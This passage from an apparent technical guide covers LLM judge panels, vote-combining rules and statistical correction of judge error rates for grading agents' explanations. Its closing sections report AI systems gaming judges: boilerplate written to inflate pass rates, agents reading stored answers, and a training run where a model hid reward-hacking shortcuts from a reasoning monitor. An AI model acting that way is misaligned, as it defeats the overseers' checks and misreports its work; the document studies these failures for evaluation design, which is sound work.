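| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation of events | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *SLMJury*, best of ten panels | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| *LLMAdBench*, first comparison | 8 | 47.87% | 48.14% |
| *LLMAdBench*, second comparison | 8 | 50.43% | 50.32% |

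None of the panels clearly beat its best member, and some did much worse. Choosing the best judge after seeing the results slightly inflates its score, but not by enough to explain a gap of 6.5 points on 1,000 items.

Weighting the votes did not help much either. Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error rates as the real judges but made their errors independently. In the main test, the simulated panel was 94% accurate, 22 points above the real one. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or using a standard statistical method to estimate their error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the simulated and real panels on any of the four tests.

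Comparing a panel with its best judge is a demanding test, though, because nobody can identify that judge without a reference. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges individually averaged 67.5%, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher. A panel therefore reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge when there are no labelled examples to guide the choice. Someone who has labelled examples can test the candidates and use only the best one, which in *SLMJury* took a third as many calls as the panel.

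The comparison also explains why early results looked more favorable. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which popularized panels, compared several small models from different companies with one large judge. The panel did better on several datasets at up to one-seventh of the cost, according to the summary in *LLM-FACETS* (2026). A panel of cheap judges can replace an expensive judge even if the panel is not much better than its own best member.

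None of the panels in the table graded agents' explanations, and Kohli notes that errors may correlate differently on open-ended tasks. The correlations in the table are a reason to measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate in one's own panel, but they may not predict the result.

### One model in several roles

In ChatEval, an early example of the role-based approach, several copies of a model with different roles discussed a response before scoring it. Yu reports that this raised the correlation with human scores by roughly 10% to 16% over a single judge, and that the benefit shrank when all the copies had the same role.

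Ji (2026) examined such a panel in more detail in *More Debate, Same Evidence*. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decided whether a text supported a claim, much as a judge might check an explanation against a log. One acted as a skeptic and looked for contradictions and gaps, one acted as an advocate and accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and one acted as a domain expert and checked names, quantities and coverage. They voted after two rounds of discussion.

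Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it. But the single judge was GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, so the gains may have come from using a better model rather than several judges. On the dataset with the largest gain, the panel was 1.3 points less accurate than a single judge when a reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini.

The comparisons within the panel are more informative. The advocate's and the expert's errors had correlations of 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. By the formula above, applied to all three pairs, the three roles are worth only 1.1 to 1.4 independent judges. Ji also tried seven rewritten sets of instructions. The panel got 49 of 120 test claims wrong under every set, including the original. The best rewrite corrected seven cases, all of them claims on which the panel had previously abstained.

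The skeptic was the most independent member on some datasets, but the voting rule gave it little influence. Two matching votes settled the verdict, and the skeptic's veto applied only if no two members agreed. Since the advocate and the expert usually agreed, they could outvote the skeptic when it disagreed with them.

### Letting the judges debate

In a debate, judges see each other's verdicts and reasons and may change their minds. This could help if one judge notices something the others missed. It could also destroy useful disagreement, as *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) found with seven judges from seven companies.

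The judges first decided separately whether programs were correct, then debated for three rounds. For the 291 programs with readable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% before the debate to 92.4% after three rounds. Before the debate, 16 of the majority's 24 errors had at least one dissenting vote, which could have prompted someone to check. After three rounds, all 22 of the majority's errors were unanimous.

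Persuasion explains little of this. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without seeing any other verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as in the full debate. When the judges saw made-up verdicts with generic reasons, 89.5% of their changes were toward the made-up majority. The judges gave unreadable replies more often on contested programs, which left the 291 programs easier than average, so the exact figures may not apply to hard cases.

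*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favorable account of debate. Five copies of GPT-4o discussed exam questions they had disagreed on. Answers changed in 37% of cases even without information from the other copies, which fits Shu's result. But if at least one copy had the right answer, the discussion corrected more answers than it made wrong. Debate can therefore spread a right answer that is already in the group. Explanations are a harder case because there is no verifiable answer for the discussion to converge on, a point *POIROT* (2026) makes about agents that diagnose their own failures.

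Debate may also make judges more sensitive to irrelevant details. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired a judge with a critic encouraged to disagree, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same after changes such as swapping the order of two responses. On one benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini in both roles, consistency under swapping fell from 79% to 67% after one round of debate. With a critic modified to ignore order, consistency rose to 83% by the third round. The measure also counts verdicts that would have changed on a plain rerun, and a longer exchange gives more opportunities for such random changes, so the fall to 67% may overstate the bias.

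Researchers who want judges to debate should first record each judge's independent verdict. These verdicts show where the judges disagreed, and a simple vote on them may be as accurate as the debate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier work that found no significant difference between debate and independent answers when both used the same rule to combine answers.

### Judges that review other judges

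A "meta-judge" grades other judges' judgments. It typically receives the original prompt, the response, and the first judge's score and reasons (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*). It can discard weak judgments, select the best one, or write a new verdict that draws on all of them.

A meta-judge could catch a judge whose verdict contradicts its own comments, as happened in Ghafouri's study. But a meta-judge that sees only the same material as the judge has no more information about the agent. If the judge writes that the listings confirm the five-minute walk, the meta-judge will find that reasoning sound.

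The results so far are mixed. Silva and colleagues describe a system that improved precision by more than 15% on a benchmark for judges by keeping only judgments that scored above a threshold. The figure therefore excludes the discarded judgments. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, meta-judges were about as consistent as single judges overall, typically within 2%, though larger groups of first judges made them more resistant to changes in order. The approach adds at least one call per explanation. Silva and colleagues list sensitivity to the prompt and biases shared between models among the unsolved problems.

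### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge can also open files, run code or search for documents before it gives a verdict. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), giving judges different role names, making extra model calls or taking a vote does not by itself mean that a panel gathers evidence.

An early version assessed coding agents on 55 development tasks. Yu reports that its verdicts differed from the human majority in 0.3% of cases, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only the final output. The two judges used different methods and saw different evidence, so the comparison does not show that the early version was better at reasoning about the same material.

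Judges that gather their own evidence lose most of their advantage when the evidence is fixed in advance. You et al. compiled results on three benchmarks in which judges compare two supplied responses. On one, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 66.7%, and the best ordinary judge trained to reason scored 67.7%. On another, the best evidence-gathering judge led by 83.7% to 73.9%, but the other evidence-gathering judges did worse than the ordinary ones. These benchmarks offer little to investigate, so they are a poor test of judges whose main strength is finding missing facts.

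Gathering evidence also creates new ways to fail, since a judge may check the wrong claim, misread a test result or follow a malicious instruction on a web page. If one model extracts the facts and another grades the explanation against them, the two do not provide independent views, because a mistake in the extraction also affects the grade.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The rule for combining the judges' verdicts determines which mistakes get through. Suppose three independent judges grade 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are faulty. Each judge catches 75% of the faulty explanations and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Assume also that anyone who reviews a disagreement always decides correctly.

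| Rule | Faulty ones caught (of 100) | Sound ones flagged (of 900) | Read by a person | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 75 | 90 | 0 | That judge's quirks |
| Majority | 84 | 25 | 0 | Outvotes the only judge that noticed a fault |
| Lowest score (any flag fails) | 98 | 244 | 0 | The strictest judge decides |
| Disagreements go to a person | 98 | 1 | 299 | Unanimous mistakes get through |

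If the judges always made the same mistakes, each of the four rules would catch 75 faults and raise 90 false alarms. The judges would never disagree, so there would be no disputed cases for a person to read.

**Averaging** uses the size of each score, but it works badly if judges use the scale differently. In *EvoLM* (2026), which combined five small judges to train another model, averaging led to a score of 37.9% on a benchmark for judges, compared with 42.7% for majority voting. Averaging did better in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which combined verdicts from reworded prompts. On three datasets, averages correlated with human scores at 0.54 to 0.55, and majority verdicts at 0.44 to 0.47. The results may differ because rewording a prompt changes how the scale is used less than replacing the model does.

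The median limits the influence of an unusual score. If three judges give an explanation 5, 5 and 1, the average is 3.7 and the median is 5. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median so that two judges can overrule an unusually strict or lenient one. But the judge that gave the 1 may be the only one that checked the log, so the individual scores are worth keeping.

**Majority voting** costs as much as averaging and suits pass-or-fail verdicts, but its result can depend heavily on one judge. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.1% of verdicts, so the third judge, GPT-5.4, decided those.

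A majority vote is also lenient when most of the judges are lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade written feedback on students' faulty programs, a task close to grading explanations. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback.

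**Taking the lowest score** gives every judge a veto. It makes sense when a missed fault does much more harm than a false alarm, but each added judge raises the number of false alarms. Jain and colleagues used a milder version, in which any four of the 14 judges could together reject a comment. The panel then rejected more of the invalid comments (31%) and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The largest error in the estimated share of valid comments fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points.

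The veto still let most of the invalid comments through, so it improved the totals more than it improved the individual verdicts. Choosing four as the threshold also required human labels. When Jain and colleagues instead used human labels to estimate and correct for each judge's bias, the largest error was only 1.2 points.

**Sending disagreements to a person** catches more errors but can require a lot of reading. In Kohli's main test, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Reviewing all of them would have exposed 251 of the panel's 280 errors and missed the 29 on which the judges were unanimous. In Shu's study, reviewing only the 4–3 splits in the first vote would have meant checking 98 of 600 programs, but would have exposed only about a third of the errors. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for automatic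 verdicts, where requiring more agreement makes each verdict more certain but leaves more cases undecided.

The reader should also get a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed, and a reader who sees only the disagreements would miss those errors.

### What a vote cannot repair

Judges vote on the question in the prompt, even if it is the wrong one, as the question of correctness was for Arunkumar V's denied applicants. People also have to define faithfulness before they count votes, because a vote can't settle the definition. Young's lenient three-judge pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed mainly over what counts as faithful.

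Using a panel's agreement as the reference makes shared errors impossible to find. For 553 of their 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the verdict given by at least 90% of their judge configurations as the correct label. If nearly all the configurations misread an answer, their error was counted as correct. The judges were given the correct exam answers, so such cases may be rare, but the 96.5% accuracy figure can't rule them out. Shared errors do occur in *STRIVE* (2026), which compared judges with people on how plausible statements were. All 11 judge configurations missed the same five of 30 difficult items.

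A different kind of evidence can expose these errors because it fails for different reasons. A judge may accept a program because the code looks right, whereas a test result depends on what the program does. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests. When the test result replaced one judge's vote, it changed the majority verdict in only 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate, all of them corrections, and in none afterward. The effect was small because one vote out of seven matters only when the others are nearly tied.

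Judgments should therefore follow the evidence on questions it can settle. Shu counted a program as correct only if it passed the full set of tests, so a program that failed any test was wrong, but one that passed a fifth of them could still fail another. It would be reasonable to let a failed test overrule any number of judges, but to treat a passed test as one more piece of evidence. Shu tried a cruder rule that let the test result overrule the panel whether the program passed or failed. After the debate, this rule changed very few of the panel's verdicts, and only a third of those changes were right.

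Suppose nine judges all accept the five-minute walk as the reason for the hotel agent's booking, but in the engineers' repeated reruns, the number of reviews makes a difference and the distance doesn't. The reruns are much better evidence about the cause than nine readings of the same sentence, so counting them as one vote out of ten would give them too little weight.

Two kinds of evidence can also disagree without either being wrong. For example, a judge may pass an honest explanation of a poker move while the *TriEx* checker marks the move itself as bad. Averaging the two results would hide this disagreement, so it is better to keep them separate.

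To find out whether a panel is worth its cost, researchers can test it like a single judge, with a few additions:

1. **Collect independent verdicts on explanations with known labels.** No judge should see another's verdict.

2. **Measure how the judges' errors correlate, and apply the formula.** Kohli's estimates settled down after about 200 items. A new member with a familiar set of errors adds little, whichever company made it.

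3. **Compare the panel with its best member.** Choose that member on one half of the explanations and make the comparison on the other half, so that luck does not favor it.

4. **Read the unanimous mistakes.** If they have something in common, such as a missing fact or a misleading definition, change the prompt or the question before adding judges.

5. **Check some unanimous verdicts with evidence that does not come from reading the explanation.** For the hotel agent, engineers could take a random sample of the explanations that every judge passed and rerun those bookings with altered listings.

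## Reporting the result and deciding what may rest on it

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 explanations and flags 400 as faulty. Some of the 400 are false alarms, and some of the 600 it passed are faulty, so the true share of faulty explanations is probably not 40%. Researchers who know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate that share.

### Correcting the flagged rate

A judge's flags consist of the faults it catches and the sound explanations it flags wrongly:

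flagged rate = true fault rate × detection rate + (1 − true fault rate) × false alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true fault rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Epidemiologists developed the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

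In the test with planted faults in math solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a detection rate of 94.7% and a false alarm rate of 29.6%. If the same rates held for these 1,000 explanations, the true fault rate would be

(0.400 − 0.296) / (0.947 − 0.296) = 0.104 / 0.651 ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

With its rates of 92.0% and 10.4%, o4-mini would flag about 23% of the same explanations. A reader who saw "40% flagged" in one paper and "23% flagged" in another could easily conclude that the first paper's agent explained itself worse, even if the two judges had graded the same explanations.

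Raw rates tend to be too high when faults are rare and too low when they are common. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the raw rate is too high unless more than about 85% of the explanations are faulty. The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as −7% if DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged only 25% of the explanations. Chance can produce a slightly negative estimate, but a clearly negative one suggests that the error rates don't apply to these explanations.

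### The added uncertainty

The corrected figure depends on three estimates: the flagged rate p, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. If the judge grades n explanations, and researchers measured its error rates on m₁ faulty and m₀ sound ones, the standard error of the corrected rate θ is approximately

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² d(1 − d)/m₁ ) / (d − f).

The table shows the resulting 95% margins around the 16% estimate, in percentage points, when each judge grades 1,000 explanations. The margins omit the minor adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples.

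| Explanations used to measure the error rates | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sound, 50 faulty | ±17 | ±9 |
| 78 sound, 22 faulty | ±14 | ±8 |
| 450 sound, 450 faulty | ±7 | ±4 |

With 50 sound and 50 faulty labelled explanations, DeepSeek-V3.1's result is consistent with a fault rate anywhere from zero to a third. Grading a million more explanations would reduce the margin of error only from 17 points to 16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. The second row divides a fixed number of labels using a rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues, which here gives about 3.5 sound explanations for each faulty one.

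Dividing by d − f magnifies every error, so a judge that barely separates sound explanations from faulty ones produces a very wide interval.

Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. In their example, the judge accepts 30% of all the answers, so the corrected estimate is 0% and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. But for the same judge and an estimate of 33%, the formula above gives nearly 900 labels. In Lee and colleagues' test on human preferences between chatbots, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

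### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

If people have to label explanations anyway, they could skip the judge and estimate the fault rate directly from their labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is better, for a judge that is equally accurate on sound and faulty explanations. If that accuracy is below about 85%, using the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates is never worthwhile. At 90%, it is worthwhile only if between 17% and 83% of the explanations are faulty, and at 95%, only if between 6% and 94% are. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot preferences, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model, was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

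A different method uses the human labels for both purposes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the problem it addresses: a small human-labeled set gives an imprecise estimate, and a large set of judge verdicts gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human estimate and uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the sample:

estimate = human fault rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

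Suppose a judge grades 10,000 explanations and flags 40%. People label a random 200 of the 10,000 and find 18% faulty, while the judge flags 42% of the same 200. The sample therefore looks slightly worse than the whole set, so the estimate corrects the human figure to 18 + λ × (40 − 42). With λ = 1, that is 16%. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the uncertainty. For a judge like DeepSeek-V3.1, λ would be about 0.4, giving 17%. If the judge's verdicts are worthless, λ falls to about 0 and only the human estimate remains.

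If the true fault rate is 16%, 200 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 5.1 percentage points. Adding a very large number of verdicts from a judge with DeepSeek-V3.1's error rates would reduce the margin to 4.4 points, and a judge with o4-mini's error rates would reduce it to 3.6. Using the 200 labels only to measure DeepSeek-V3.1's error rates would leave a margin of about 9 points, which is wider than the margin from the labels alone.

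Researchers can also use the judge selectively. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. The researchers trained a classifier to predict on which comparisons GPT-5.2 and people would agree, so that they could keep GPT-5.2's labels for those.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, the corrected figure estimates how many explanations they would label faithful, not how many are faithful.

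### Error rates that do not carry over

If DeepSeek-V3.1's false alarm rate on the hotel agent's explanations were 20%, instead of the 29.6% measured on math steps, the corrected fault rate would be 27% instead of 16%. If it were 35%, the corrected rate would be 8%. If the false alarm rate were 29.6% but the judge detected only 60% of the faults that agents make naturally, flagging 40% of the explanations would imply that 34% were faulty.

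Most test sets contain a larger share of faulty explanations than the set being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that this difference does not by itself bias the 1978 correction, provided the judge's error rates on sound explanations and on faulty ones are each the same in both sets. The difference does bias prediction-powered inference, which needs a labeled sample that represents the whole set being evaluated.

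The judge's error rates can also differ between the systems it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two small models' answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B. The difference between the two rates in the correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Measured against the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

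| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| 1978 correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| 1978 correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the raw result with shared error rates made it worse, and the resulting interval still excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right but greatly overstated the lead. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them. For agents' explanations, that means labeling a random sample of explanations from each agent.

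### What the report should contain

The table adapts Fiedler's checklist to explanations and adds several items.

| Item | Example for the hotel agent |
|---|---|
| The question, the full prompt and the pass mark | "Do the listings support the stated reason?", scored from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 a pass |
| The judge's exact version and settings | Model identifier, temperature, date, and any limit on the length of the log |
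| The raw rate and the corrected rate | 40% flagged, 16% after correction, with the method named |
| Detection and false alarm rates | Both rates with intervals, the number of cases and where they came from |
| A confidence interval and what it covers | Sampling of bookings, measurement of the error rates, repeated runs |
| Results under a second judge | The second judge's rates, and how often each judge flagged what the other passed |
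| Unreadable replies | The number, reported separately from passes and fails |

Readers need the full prompt to see which property the judge assessed. They also need the judge model's version, because a company can replace the model without changing its name, and the old error rates may not apply to the new one.

Unreadable replies from a judge can create a false result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic search for a better prompt for a judge of code quality. The search replaced the whole grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then no longer contained scores, so the software gave everything a default score of 3. Most of the reference scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the search selected the broken prompt.

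The report should also show where the judges disagreed. Counts like Young's, which separate the cases that only one classifier accepted, show which classifier was stricter. A single "consensus" rate would hide this. A file with every judge's verdict on each explanation lets readers examine the disputed cases.

### A ranking, a range or a single number

A report can give the result as a single number when the question is clear, the judge's error rates were measured on the same kind of explanations as those being judged, and its detection rate is far above its false alarm rate. The number still needs an uncertainty interval.

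A range is appropriate when defensible judges give different results, and Young recommends reporting one for faithfulness. But the range is not a confidence interval, because judges that share a mistake can all err in the same direction. If the judges measure different things, such as whether a text mentions a hint and whether it gives the hint as a reason, two labeled figures are more informative than a range.

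If a judge has the same error rates for two agents, their ranking survives but the gap between them shrinks. On average,

measured difference = (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true difference.

As a judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 would shrink a 20-point difference between agents to 13 points. Ranking the agents is therefore reasonable when the judge's error rates are similar for each agent, the gap is well outside the margin of error, and a second judge gives the same order.

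Correcting with shared error rates is risky when two models are nearly tied, even if the measured difference in the judge's error rates could be due to chance. That was the case on math questions in Fiedler, where the two models were only 0.3 points apart, yet the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When the error rates look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method with the most favorable estimate. If the detection rate is barely above the false alarm rate, the report should rely on the human labels alone.

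### Optimizing against the judge

So far, the agent's explanations have not depended on the judge, but they will if developers use its verdicts to choose or train the agent. Suppose a program has the agent write 20 versions of a faulty explanation and keeps any that the judge passes. A judge that catches 94.7% of faults, independently each time, would pass a single version only 5.3% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the 20 about 66% of the time (1 − 0.947²⁰).

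Wahi saw this happen with explanations. One model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an agent that looked for violations in contracts. A judge compared the agent's reasons with those of human reviewers, and the score counted toward the agent's result. The rewriting model added boilerplate to every explanation, full of terms the judge tended to reward. The pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding violations.

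Wahi proposes treating the judge as an adviser and giving fixed checks the authority to overrule it. In this system, a change to the agent's instructions has to pass three stages:

1. **Fixed checks.** A program rejects changes that are too large, break the required output format, or tell the agent to read files or run commands. The judge cannot reverse a rejection.
2. **The judge.** A language model assesses what the program cannot, such as whether a new rule is general or only fits one test case.
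3. **A rerun of the tests.** The software applies the change, and reverses it if the agent's pass rate falls.

Over about 50 rounds of rewriting on ten sets of tasks, Wahi counted 13 changes that were rejected or reversed. Six of these had passed the fixed checks and the judge but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge could not reliably predict a change's effect from reading it.

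The 13 cases are weaker evidence for the fixed checks. Wahi did not run the system without the checks for comparison. The count also includes the placeholder prompt, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Two other rejected changes broke a limit on examples that the rewriting model's instructions did not mention. Most sets had fewer than 20 cases, and all the models came from one family.

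The rerun also depends partly on the judge, because on some tasks a judge decides what counts as a pass. The boilerplate explanations would probably have passed the rerun, since they raised the pass rate. Held-out test cases would not have exposed them if the same judge graded those too. Catching this kind of gaming requires a measure that does not depend on the judge, such as the agent's precision at finding violations.

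Wahi also recommends adding a test case that no honest agent can pass. One such case, included by accident, exposed agents that had found stored answers on the computer. They passed all 47 cases in a set of contracts, but their pass rate was 68.1% when they had no access to the files.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a related result from a training run in which Google mistakenly subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for shortcuts. Taking a shortcut, also known as reward hacking, means earning a high score without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

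According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

This was one small run that did not contribute to any production model, and the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions, but it does not show that the penalty caused the 26% increase, since training can encourage shortcuts for other reasons.

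Some developers avoid the problem by leaving the reasoning out of the reward. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewards only outcomes, because grading the reasoning could teach a model to trick the grader. An earlier stage, which used example responses, did put some pressure on the reasoning.

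Training against a judge can also invalidate the correction for its errors. Suppose 16% of an agent's explanations are faulty before and after training, but the agent learns to write faults that the judge misses, and the judge's detection rate drops from 94.7% to 60%. The flagged rate falls from 40% to about 34%. Correcting with the old error rates now gives a fault rate of 7%, so faults seem to have fallen by more than half when their true rate hasn't changed. Developers who train on a judge's verdicts therefore need to measure its error rates again on the new explanations and keep some evidence, such as reruns of the hotel bookings with altered listings, out of the training signal.
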